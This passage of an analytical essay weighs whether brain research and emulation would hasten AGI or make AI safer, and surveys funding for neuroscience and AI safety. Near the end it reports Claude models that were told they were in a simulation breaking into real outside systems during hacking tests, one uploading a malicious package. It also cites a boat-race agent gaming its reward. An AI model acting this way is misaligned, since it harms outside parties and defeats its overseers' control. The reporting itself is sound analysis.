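The first two premises fit the history of the field. Researchers have the wiring of a whole fly brain but not its learning rules, and their best recordings come from small animals. In principle, a project could scan a brain in complete detail and simulate it without understanding how it works, and then there would be no useful halfway stage. But nobody can make such a scan. Real projects save work by finding out which details they can leave out, and an engineer would want to know the same thing.

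Real projects also fill gaps in their data with machine learning, as Lappalainen's team did for the fly's visual circuits. The more of an emulation comes from training, the less reason there is to expect it to think like the original brain, even if it works well. An AI company might be happy with that mixture of brain data and training.

Premise 4 is also plausible. On 3 September 2026, Google and its partners announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). Two weeks later, *Balatro fan claims they trained Google fruit fly brain simulation* (Roach, 2026) reported that a hobbyist was training a simulated fly brain to play Balatro, a card game based on poker, and that it was succeeding about 20% of the time. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose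 Computer Vision* (2026) describes a more serious project, which turns the fly's visual circuits into a general network for analysing pictures and tests it on images ranging from handwritten digits to brain scans.

Emulation researchers would probably struggle to keep their findings secret, because such a large project would need many kinds of specialist, some of whom would later take other jobs. Rivals would learn where to look even from a rumour that some method worked.

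Premise 3 is the hardest to assess. A fly that usually loses at cards is not a threat, but we can infer little from AI's past borrowing from brain science about what engineers could do with the brain's rules of plasticity, most of which are still unknown.

A better test would come if researchers worked out an important rule of plasticity, such as the one that determines which of the day's events a mouse remembers. Companies whose AI agents forget things would probably try the rule within weeks. If it helped, premise 3 would look much stronger. If engineers tried several such rules and none beat the methods they already had, there would be good reason to doubt the argument.

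Plasticity also matters more to AI than a perfect copy of a brain with fixed synapses. Such a copy might act like the original person for half a minute, but its behavior would soon diverge from hers because it could not form lasting memories. In that respect it would resemble the language models engineers already have.

Even a complete emulation of a human brain might do little to speed AI up, because it would be so expensive to run. One rough estimate is that an emulation running at normal speed would need about 20,000 H100 chips. At $2 an hour for each chip, it would cost $40,000 an hour. The estimate depends heavily on how much detail the emulation needs, but a cost near this might lead developers to copy a few of the brain's methods instead of emulating the whole brain.

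The argument is most worrying if Hawkins is right that engineers cannot build AGI until they know how the brain works, because partial emulations would then give them the knowledge they lack. Partial emulations would matter less if engineers could build AGI by their own methods. Critics who share Hawkins's view therefore can't treat more brain science as a safe alternative to worrying about superintelligence.

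### A day for $100 million

By a rough calculation from 2026, spending $100 million on whole brain emulation would bring AGI closer by about a day, which would make the danger tiny.

The calculation multiplies two fractions. One is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, for which it uses 3%. A generous count of past advances puts this share at about 20% over the whole history of AI, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. Spending also suggests a low figure, because the world spends perhaps $100–200 billion a year on AI research and $2–4 billion on neuroscience research into how brains compute.

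The other fraction is how much of the relevant neuroscience the money would pay for. If the field spends about $1.5 billion a year, $100 million is about 7% of that. So the gain is

0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days.

This estimate doesn't depend on when AGI would otherwise arrive. If AGI is ten years away, neuroscience contributes 3% of ten years' progress, or 0.3 years. But $100 million is then only 0.7% of what the field spends over the decade, and 0.7% of 0.3 years is again 0.0021 years.

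This assumes that neuroscience helps AI a little every year. It might instead contribute nothing for decades and then supply the one idea that AI was missing. An alternative version of the calculation therefore assumes a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that brings AGI five years closer. That averages to a gain of one year per decade, so this version uses 10% instead of 3%. Flourish's $500 million would fund about 35% of a year's relevant neuroscience, five times the share that $100 million would fund.

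| How neuroscience helps | $100 million | $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| A little every year (3%) | 0.8 days | 3.8 days |
| Rare breakthroughs (10%) | 2.6 days | 12.8 days |

Even the largest figure is only 12.8 days. It is an average of about a 1 in 140 chance that a breakthrough brings AGI forward by five years and a much larger chance of no gain. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone might care a great deal about that 1 in 140 chance.

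If the relevant field spends only $500 million a year, another figure in circulation, the basic answer rises from 0.8 days to 2.2, which is still small. The figures depend much more on the assumption that each new dollar will help AI as much as the average dollar of relevant neuroscience has. Most of that research isn't aimed at finding a learning algorithm that engineers could use, whereas Flourish is looking for little else. If Flourish had even a 1% chance of a discovery that brought AGI five years closer, its money would bring AGI closer by 18 days on average. At 5%, it would be 91 days. Both percentages are invented, but past averages can't rule them out.

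The record is too short to rule out rare breakthroughs. Even if there were a 20% chance of one per decade, there would be a 72% chance of seeing none in 15 years.

Comparing budgets isn't decisive either. AI companies might spend little on neuroscience even if it would be useful to them, because a company that pays for basic research can't easily stop its competitors from using the results. Investors can also change their minds. The $500 million they put into Flourish is about a third of the yearly spending assumed in the calculation for the whole relevant field.

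Five years is an optimistic but not absurd estimate of how far one discovery could advance AI. Suppose engineers learned to train a model the size of Llama 3 on as few words as a child hears. They would need about 100,000 times less data and, if the computation per word stayed the same, 100,000 times less computation. On Epoch AI's figures, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, so it takes about five years to grow that much. But the brain may do much more computation per word. At Carlsmith's central guess of 10^15 FLOP per second, it performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 13 years, roughly a hundredth of what the largest Llama 3 model took to train. A hundredfold saving equals only about two years of that growth.

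However, a discovery can't bring AGI five years closer if AGI is only two years away. Flourish hopes for its breakthrough by about 2031, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. If that forecast is right, discoveries about the brain will probably come too late to affect when AGI arrives. If it is wrong because today's methods stop improving, AI companies will have more time to study the brain and a much stronger reason to do so. Neuroscience's small influence on AI over the past 15 years would then be a poor guide to the next 15.

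## Could brain science slow AI down or make it safer?

Some people who fear superintelligence want more brain science. They hope it will delay AI, help engineers give machines decent motives, or produce digital human minds that people could trust more than AI.

### Drawing money and people away from AI

Brain science is probably too small a field to delay AI. The world spends about 50 times as much on AI research as on studying how brains compute. Suppose funders doubled this neuroscience budget by taking $3 billion a year from AI research. If AI progress fell in proportion, by about 2%, AGI would come about a week later for every year of the transfer. But if this neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress, as the one-day estimate assumes, doubling its budget would bring AGI about eleven days sooner for every year. These figures are too rough to show which effect is larger. AI investors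 might also replace the missing $3 billion.

Losing researchers to brain science could hurt AI research more than losing funding, because some researchers are very hard to replace. But AI companies pay far more than universities and have been hiring neuroscientists. Fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on brain emulation, so the field would have to grow much larger before it could absorb many AI researchers.

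Discoveries about how complicated the brain is have not so far made investors lose hope of matching it, though future ones might. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues reported that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron, but spending on AI kept rising. Investors mostly look at what AI can do and what it earns, and neither depends on how complicated a neuron is.

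If AI did stall, news about the brain's complexity might even attract money to AI, as it did for Flourish. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research plan from a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists three weaknesses of current AI: it cannot interact with the physical world, its learning is brittle, and it needs too much energy and data. For each, it names principles from neuroscience that might help. If the plan succeeds, AI will become more capable.

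### Choosing what to discover first

Differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones by choosing what to work on first. It doesn't require anyone to stop a technology for good. For example, a town that is going to get both gas heating and gas alarms will be safer if the alarms come first. The strategy works only if people can tell which technology is protective and can advance it without advancing the other just as much.

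Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, applies this idea to brain research in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex and the cerebellum and makes up more than 90% of the brain. Byrnes thinks it starts out producing more or less random output and becomes useful through experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify.

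Some of these circuits act on their own. When a dark shape grows larger overhead, often because a bird is diving, a circuit in a mouse's brainstem makes it run. The mouse could not safely learn this by trial and error. Other circuits supply drives by rewarding the learning part for some things and punishing it for others. A squirrel's cortex and a person's may learn in similar ways, but the squirrel's drives make burying nuts rewarding.

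*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) finds support for this division in recent atlases of the mouse brain. The atlases show that neuron types are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex repeats largely the same types from one area to the next. Researchers had expected the cortex to have the most types, but the pattern makes sense if the cortex runs a few general learning methods and the deep regions do hundreds of separate jobs. One of those jobs is swallowing, which requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order without letting food into the airway.

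Stimulation experiments also provide some direct evidence that deep regions supply drives. Researchers can make rodents thirsty by stimulating particular groups of cells, and stimulation deep in the human brain has produced despair, shame and extreme generosity. The atlases are evidence independent of Byrnes, but Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring this interpretation of them. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also takes the division from him.

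Byrnes wants scientists to understand the steering part first, ideally long before the learning part. If they work out the learning part first, engineers could build a very capable machine and give it whatever drives were easy to program, such as increasing a bank balance. The engineers might want to add compassion but not know how. He doesn't expect compassion to come automatically with intelligence, since some highly intelligent people have very little compassion.

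Neuroscientists are mostly working in the opposite order. According to Byrnes, nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning part, asking how rewards change an animal's behavior and hardly ever how its brain decides what to reward.

He thinks connectomes could help correct this. A map of the cortex reveals little about how animals learn, but a map of the hypothalamus shows circuits that genes specify, so it should apply to other animals of the same species. Researchers have also measured few of these circuits, except where a disease gave them a reason to. They know a lot about hunger circuits, for example, because they study obesity.

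In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose spending $150 million over five years to map the brains of five small mammals: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. They chose these animals because their social behavior differs so much. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies. Differences in the circuits deep in their brains might show what makes a mammal sociable.

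The proposal works out at $30 million per brain, which looks low, since Schons expects the first mouse map alone to cost a few hundred million. Payne also runs E11 Bio, which develops the mapping technology.

### Drives are hard to study alone

The main objection is that the two parts of the brain cannot be studied separately. Chen and Macosko themselves call them "tightly coupled". Suppose a woman reads in a text message that her brother has lost his job, and feels sorry for him. Her genes can't contain a circuit for recognising text messages or jobs. She learned those concepts, and nobody could have known in advance which neurons would store them. Yet those neurons somehow affect the circuits that make her feel sorry.

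Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) treats this as a central difficulty and sketches how the instincts might work. To test such a sketch, researchers would need to learn something about how the cortex represents concepts, and that knowledge might help engineers build more capable AI.

Scientists can easily understand learning before they understand drives, but the reverse may be hard. For example, a scientist who studies how rewards change a rat's behaviour only needs something the rat likes, such as cheese. She doesn't have to know why its brain rewards cheese.

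Even hunger is hard to study on its own. The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?* reports that researchers found new clues about how hunger competes with thirst and other drives by recording and controlling neurons in several brain regions at once.

Some drives would also make AI more capable. Byrnes thinks an AGI would probably need something like curiosity, at least early in its training. Maps of whole brains also include the cortex, and Marblestone and Payne advertise their maps as a guide to designing energy-efficient chips.

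Byrnes can reply that he wants research on drives to get a head start, which doesn't require separating it completely from research on learning. He is probably right that wiring maps would add more to scientists' knowledge of drives than of learning. Even people who think partial brain emulation would be dangerous are inclined to make an exception for such maps.

A greater weakness is his assumption that AGI will learn as brains do. In 2023 he expected language models to level off before they could transform the world, and he was planning for a later kind of AI. His forecast looked less likely by late 2026. If AGI develops from language models instead, engineers will have to turn a circuit that makes a vole stay near its mate into a training signal for a machine that has no body. Nobody has shown that this would work.

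In The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), Chen and Macosko suggest a more general lesson for AI safety, that a few basic wants can keep control of a much larger thinking system. People keep getting hungry whatever they learn. But hunger, which evolved to keep them well fed, now leads many to eat so much sugar that they become ill. Chen and Macosko compare this to an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but spun in circles because it scored more points by collecting power-ups. So engineers would need to give AI wants that last and that still lead to good behaviour in situations nobody planned for. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes still calls programming good social motives an unsolved problem.

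### What else could neuroscience offer AI safety?

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, examine eight ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer. Their list is broader than Byrnes's plan, and some of the proposals have more than one aim:

| Aim | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Robustness: AI copes with unexpected inputs | Model the senses in detail and copy what makes them hard to fool; train AI partly on brain recordings |
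| Specification: AI does what people mean | Work out what the brain rewards; train AI in stages modelled on evolution; train it partly on brain recordings |
| Assurance: people can check what AI is doing | Use neuroscientists' methods for interpretability; build AI from models of human reasoning |
| Simulation: a program reproduces a mind, including what makes it safe | Simulate brains together with bodies; simulate brains from connectomes and recordings; build AI from models of human reasoning |

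Mineault and colleagues want to copy only the brain's useful traits, such as reliable perception and the ability to cooperate, because people start wars and favour their own group. They also prefer methods that make AI safer without making it much more capable.

Some of the clearest evidence that brain science could make AI safer concerns robustness. Changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice can make an image-recognition network label a panda a gibbon. In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues put a model of the first stage of the visual cortex at the front of several networks and found that this made them harder to fool. That is a benefit, but the same robustness would make a dangerous machine more dangerous.

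More recent results raise the same difficulty. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) cites a study in which researchers trained a speech model to match people's brain scans. The model reportedly generalised better and used data more efficiently. Both are among the main improvements AI companies already want from brain science, and neither shows that a model has better motives.

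Interpretability has the best record, since its researchers already use neuroscientists' methods. But they can usually borrow these methods without any new discovery about the brain, so this is a weak reason to fund more brain research. Some other projects have an even weaker connection to safety. The Foresight Institute describes a plan to measure how every neuron in a worm responds to its inputs, and says the project aims to contribute directly to AI safety. Studying a worm's 300 neurons may help researchers learn how to study larger networks, but it is unlikely to reveal much about honesty.

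Mineault and colleagues concede in a shorter post, also titled *NeuroAI for AI safety*, that neuroscience has historically moved far too slowly to affect AI in time. The number of neurons that researchers can record with electrodes doubles every 5.2 years, and the number they can film doubles every 1.6 years, while the computation used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. At those rates, in five years researchers could record about twice as many neurons with electrodes and film about nine times as many, but AI would use roughly 180 times as much computation (assuming it doubles every 8 months). Better recordings would still help medicine, so the money spent on them would not be wasted if the results came too late for AI.

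### Emulated people instead of AI

A more ambitious plan is to emulate human minds and rely on them instead of AGI. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom made a detailed case that emulation was feasible in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). They argued that researchers wouldn't have to understand how a brain thinks if they had a sufficiently detailed scan and the rules by which each small part affects its neighbours. They estimated that running the emulation would take about 10^18 FLOP per second with simple model neurons, or 10^22 with detailed electrical ones.

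Supporters of brain emulation think it would be safer because an accurate copy of a kind and sensible woman would start with her motives. Copies of her could work on AI safety. Emulated workers could also do the jobs that companies want AGI for, so society would give up less by banning AGI. Some supporters hope that an emulation could carefully improve itself until it became a superintelligence with human values.

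Carl Shulman pointed out in 2010 that copies of an emulated brain might cooperate unusually well, because each could be willing to sacrifice itself for the group. That might help solve problems that need worldwide cooperation, but a group of copies could also impose its values on everyone else. Byrnes reports that people who worry about AI have traditionally regarded emulation before AGI as desirable but unrealistic.

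A detailed case from 2026 argues that emulation would come too late and cost too much. Even on Schons's optimistic dates, a human emulation would arrive long after many forecasters expect AGI. AGI could then speed up the remaining research, but some steps would still take time:

1. Researchers would have to work out the rules of plasticity, probably by experimenting on neurons grown in a dish, which take one to three months to mature.
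2. They would need to test the whole method on a mouse, because scanning destroys the brain and they could not go back for anything they had missed.
3. They would then have to scan a human brain, and preparing the tissue alone would take several weeks.

The minimum delay after AGI is about six months, even if everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment. The delay is more likely to be a year or longer.

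One emulation would need an estimated 20,000 H100 chips (range 10,000 to 40,000), mainly because of the memory required. Storing the state of all the synapses might take 2 million gigabytes, or about 25,000 chips at 80 gigabytes each. If the world has the equivalent of 100 million H100s at the end of 2027, 1% of them could run about 50 emulations.

These emulations could not think very fast either. The program would update every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second. Each chip would take about 11 millionths of a second to calculate an update, and would also need time to exchange signals with the other chips. At five times human speed, it would have 20 millionths of a second for both. At ten times, it would have 10, which is too little for the calculation alone. The chips would cost $40,000 an hour, so even at five times human speed, an hour of the emulation's work would cost $8,000, or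 40 times the pay of someone who earns $200 an hour. The same chips could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

The emulation could cost much less. If one byte per synapse were enough, 100 trillion synapses would fit on 1,250 chips. But the lower cost would not make the first emulation arrive sooner, and AI would be getting cheaper too.

Emulations might therefore matter mainly if governments paused AI development. Suppose a pause has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, emulation takes *T* months, and early spending saves Δ months. The saving matters only if the pause would have ended just before the emulation was ready. The chance of that is about

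*h*Δe^(−*hT*).

By the 2026 estimate, spending $100 million before AGI arrives would save only about 0.3 months, because AGI would soon redo most of the work. If a pause in AI development has to last 12 months (*T*), the chance that this saving makes the difference is at most 0.9%, which occurs when the pause's collapse rate (*h*) is 1/12 per month. A pause less likely to collapse would probably last long enough without the saving, and one more likely to collapse would probably end too soon even with it.

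An emulation might not be trustworthy. Drugs, hormones and lack of sleep all change how people feel and behave, and small errors in an emulation's rules of plasticity might do the same. The emulated person could seem normal for the first minute but act as if drunk several hours later. Even a perfect copy of a good person would be in a strange position, with no body and possibly a great deal of power.

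### Enhanced people

Enhancing living people avoids the problem of copying a mind. A brain implant can help a paralysed person communicate, but it may do much less for a healthy person's intelligence. A healthy person's eyes already send the brain far more information than she takes in when she reads. She is limited mainly by how fast she can understand things, which a faster connection to a computer would not change.

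Choosing embryos by their genes could also raise human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by up to about 11 points, if scientists knew far more about the genetics of intelligence. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points using the genetic predictors available then. Either gain could be valuable across a large population, but a child conceived in December 2026 will not turn 25 until 2052, so embryo selection could help people prepare for AGI only if AGI took decades to arrive.

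## Do fears of superintelligence draw attention from the study of the mind?

Byrnes studies the brain because he worries about AI, but some critics of such worries think they usually draw attention away from the mind. For example, a student who might have become a neuroscientist could go into AI safety instead, or a donor could switch from funding brain maps to funding tests of AI models.

### Who makes the charge?

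Few people argue exactly that fears of superintelligence draw attention from the study of the mind. Mitchell comes close in her 2019 essay, where she writes that without more insight into intelligence, speculation about aligning a superintelligence "will remain in the realm of science fiction" and cannot guide policy. Someone could agree that this insight should come first and still think that the fears make people keener to get it. In her 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell criticised overconfidence in AI rather than fear of it. She again called for a science of intelligence, compared AI research to alchemy, and objected to words such as "learn" and "understand", which lead people to credit programs with more than they can do.

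By contrast, van Rooij and colleagues write that AI in current practice is "deteriorating our theoretical understanding of cognition". They support this with their theorem that no feasible method could learn to behave as people do, and with a history of the field. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI was one of the sciences of the mind. Simon gave it two goals: to make computers do clever things so that people don't have to, and to simulate people to find out how they work. Psychologists published models of thinking in AI journals into the 1990s. Then the fields drifted apart, and most AI researchers lost interest in the second goal.

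The paper calls the mistaken belief behind much of this "makeism", the idea that building a mind is enough to explain one. Suppose a psychologist studying how people judge risks questions a language model instead of volunteers because it is quicker. If the model's answers differ from people's in ways she doesn't check, her theory of people will be wrong. Radboud University reports a comparison between AI models and tide tables, which people made long before they knew what caused the tides. Olivia Guest, one of the paper's authors, also warns there that scientists who leave their theorising to AI may lose the skill.

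The psychologist Marc Coutanche is more explicit about money in *Reserve the term 'model organism' for biological systems* (The Transmitter, 2026). A model organism is a species, such as the mouse or the fruit fly, that biologists study to learn about others. Some researchers, including Toneva, now use the term for artificial neural networks. Coutanche thinks this risks "distorting funding priorities" and ignores the evolutionary history that living things share. A mouse's visual cortex resembles a person's partly because both inherited it from a common ancestor, which is a reason to expect findings about one to hold for the other. Networks don't share that ancestry, so researchers have to check each resemblance separately. His point about the term is fair, but the funding risk he describes doesn't show that anyone has lost a grant.

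### Fear or enthusiasm?

Van Rooij's group blames hype and the large technology companies that dominate talk about AI, while Coutanche worries about scientists who find artificial networks useful. Neither blames fear of superintelligence. Larson blames the belief that superintelligence is coming, which is shared by people who fear it and people who are enthusiastic about it.

That shared belief could do harm by itself. Someone who expects AI to take over neuroscience by 2030 might see little point in spending ten years mapping the mouse brain, whether she welcomes that or dreads it. Otherwise the two attitudes lead to different behaviour. People who fear superintelligence fund safety research or campaign for a pause, while enthusiasts buy chips and hire engineers.

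Fears of superintelligence might also increase enthusiasm for AI. Some critics say that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, presumably because it makes their products sound powerful. If so, the warnings would be partly to blame for any harm the enthusiasm does to brain research. Their share of the blame would be hard to measure, and AI companies' sales are a simpler explanation for most of the investment.

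### Do warnings crowd out other concerns?

A similar charge, that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, has been properly tested. The charge dates back to at least 2016, when Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that misplaced fears about AI might divert resources. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 discussion of AI and existential risk, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

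Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They showed some participants five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated various outcomes of AI.

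The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The third, in June, repeated the main questions with 4,800 Americans. The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance, given how many tests the researchers ran.

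| What people rated | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36* (May) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42* (May) | +0.11* |

The warnings made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, though the effect was less certain when the June participants used a ten-point scale. The warnings did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harm. People rated immediate harm as more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

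The −0.42 drop is the only sign of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all were false and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about three or four would look true by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop fell just short of statistical significance, and the larger repeat did not find it. Distraction is possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

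Interest in brain science was not among the experiments' 19 outcomes. Rating scales are also a poor way to detect competition for something scarce. A participant can give two dangers the highest rating, but space on a newspaper's front page is limited, as is the number of careers a student can pursue. Reading five headlines may also affect people less than years of news coverage. Hoes was cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A better test of whether fears of superintelligence draw attention from brain research would show people the same headlines and then ask them to divide $100 among brain research, AI safety and other causes.

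The warnings may also get too little public attention to draw much away from other subjects. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't connect the warnings to their own lives. People worry more when the messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

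### Brain research budgets

Public opinion affects brain research mostly through governments. The BRAIN Initiative, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), develops tools for studying the brain and pays for much of the country's brain mapping. Its budget fell by more than a third between 2023 and 2026, while warnings about superintelligence became far more prominent. Given where the programme's money comes from, this fall is not evidence that the warnings drew attention from the study of the mind.

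Congress provides the programme's base funding through the regular budgets of ten NIH institutes and centres. The rest came from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that fixed the amount for each year from 2017 to 2026. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* and, for 2026, from *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), a notice from the Society for Neuroscience.

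| Budget year | Base | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |
| 2027, if the base stays the same | 234 | 0 | 234 |

All the falls in funding after 2023 follow the schedule that Congress wrote in 2016. Even the 2025 cut of $280 million to brain research and precision medicine only brought funding down to the level set in the Cures Act (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Congress did choose to cut the base by $238 million in 2023, when the scheduled money rose by $298 million, and it has not restored the base since. But it passed that budget in December 2022, five months before leading AI scientists and executives signed their statement about the risk of extinction. Fear of AI might have made Congress less willing to restore the base later, though nothing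 in these budget documents suggests it.

The Cures Act money has run out. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations are asking for $468 million for 2027, which would return base funding to its 2022 level. Congress had still not settled the year's science budgets in November. The stopgap law that funds the agencies expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

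Research on thinking and behaviour faces a more direct threat, the possible loss of US federal funding. The Transmitter's *Future unclear for U.S. federal funding of cognitive science* (2026) reports that one directorate of the National Science Foundation normally funds more than 60% of social and psychological research in the United States, including cognitive neuroscience. In April, President Trump asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget by more than half and to give that directorate nothing. The foundation then proposed closing the directorate and keeping only the grants that fit the administration's priorities. In August it announced $1.5 billion of new funding opportunities, none of it from that directorate.

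Fear of superintelligence is unlikely to explain these cuts. The administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and if officials do move money from psychology to AI, they will do so out of enthusiasm for AI.

### What the warnings cost

Private donors pay for much of the work on AI safety. The table compares their grants with the BRAIN Initiative's budget and with what Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spend on AI. The security expert Bruce Schneier gives the companies' figures in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*. The safety figures are sums of the entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Many of those entries are best guesses, and some count the same money twice.

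| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI development by four companies | $380 billion | $650 billion (expected) |
| AI safety grants | About $550 million | About $1.8 billion (expected) |
| BRAIN Initiative | $321 million | $429 million |

At the rate expected for 2026, the four companies will spend as much as the BRAIN Initiative's annual budget every six hours, and as much as the year's AI safety grants every day. If AI is taking resources from brain research, the companies that build it are much more likely to be responsible than the people who fear it.

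But the safety grants are no longer small compared with funding for brain research. If a tenth of the 2026 total would otherwise have gone to neuroscience, the loss would be about $180 million, nearly as much as the BRAIN Initiative loses when the Cures Act money ends. So fears of superintelligence could be drawing private money away from neuroscience, depending on what these donors would have done if they weren't worried about AI.

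Without fears of superintelligence, most funders of AI safety would probably have given their money to something other than brain science. Coefficient Giving provided about $400 million of the 2025 total, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, so the money would naturally have gone to the others. Schmidt Sciences funds academic research in several sciences and might well have chosen neuroscience, but it gave only about $10 million to AI safety in 2025. Some of the money also doesn't reflect fear of superintelligence. The OpenAI Foundation, which accounts for $250 million of the 2026 figure, includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people in the same programme. The bulletin leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, but they would be unlikely to give that money to brain science if they stopped worrying.

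### Why neuroscientists leave

AI companies do recruit neuroscientists. Rachyl Jones reports in *Now hiring* (2025) that Apple, Google and Neuralink have sought them for years and that the search has intensified. Matthew Law, who works at OpenAI, told her that companies are running out of conventional AI developers and have begun to recruit from a wider range of researchers.

The reasons people give for moving have little to do with superintelligence. Battista, who left New York University for Meta, said that academics can explore strange ideas but that in the end "you want to have an impact on people". Pay matters too. According to Schneier, Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year, which is about a fifth of the BRAIN Initiative's 2025 budget. Few neuroscientists can expect such an offer, but universities can't match much smaller ones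 either.

Cuts to public funding push people in the same direction. By June 2025 the US government had cut an estimated $323 million in NIH neuroscience grants, slightly more than the BRAIN Initiative received that year. The Transmitter's *How will the field's relationship to industry change over the next decade?* (2025) reports a survey in which most respondents expected neuroscience's ties with industry to grow, and many thought falling public funding would be one cause. Some pointed out that companies depend on universities to train their staff and could eventually run short of recruits if they hire too many academics.

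These are expectations and examples, which can't show how many people have left. Fear of AI may still account for some of the moves. Jones says interpretability is one of the two areas where neuroscience is most useful to AI companies, and many people work on interpretability because they worry about what AI might do. A neuroscientist who joins an interpretability team stops studying brains, but she is still trying to work out how a network of simple parts can think. Someone could settle the matter by following a few years of neuroscience graduates and asking those who left whether they went into safety research or ordinary product work, and why.

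### Brain research with worried backers

Concern about AI also seems to have brought some money and effort to the study of the brain. The Foresight Institute, which hopes that its worm project will contribute to AI safety, helped fund the 2025 report on brain emulation by Zanichelli and colleagues. The other funders were Fieldcrest Ventures and a company that belongs to Schons, one of the report's authors. The report's web page does not give the funders' motives, so this is only suggestive evidence that concern about AI played a part. Still, the report brought together 41 outside experts and published 24 datasets that anyone can use, which is a service to such a small field.

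Carlsmith's study of how much the brain computes is a clearer case of concern about AI leading to research on the brain. Coefficient Giving, now the largest funder of AI safety, published it as part of its work on when advanced AI might arrive. Bostrom, who did more than almost anyone to spread the fear of superintelligence, also co-wrote the 2008 plan for brain emulation.

These projects cost little compared with the $1.8 billion in safety grants. Their backers wanted answers to particular questions about brains, so the projects would not replace a broad public programme that also studies epilepsy and depression. Enthusiasm, rather than fear, led investors to put $500 million into Flourish, which is more than these projects cost and more than the BRAIN Initiative received in all of 2026.

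### Are the fears still unsubstantiated?

The charge of distraction also assumes that the fears don't deserve the attention they get. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi (2025) reads two 2025 works, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as claiming that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. He traces their reasoning to Good and Bostrom and divides it into three steps: AI improves itself explosively, this produces a superintelligence, and the superintelligence has lethal aims.

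More evidence has appeared since he wrote in November 2025. On the first link, the AI Futures Project has inferred that AI speeds up progress at Anthropic 1.7 times, while Google said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up of its own. Even a 1.7-times speed-up is not an explosion, which would require each improvement to bring the next one sooner. On the second link, AI has proved famous theorems but still misreads simple pictures.

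The evidence on the third link has changed most. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions in these cases.

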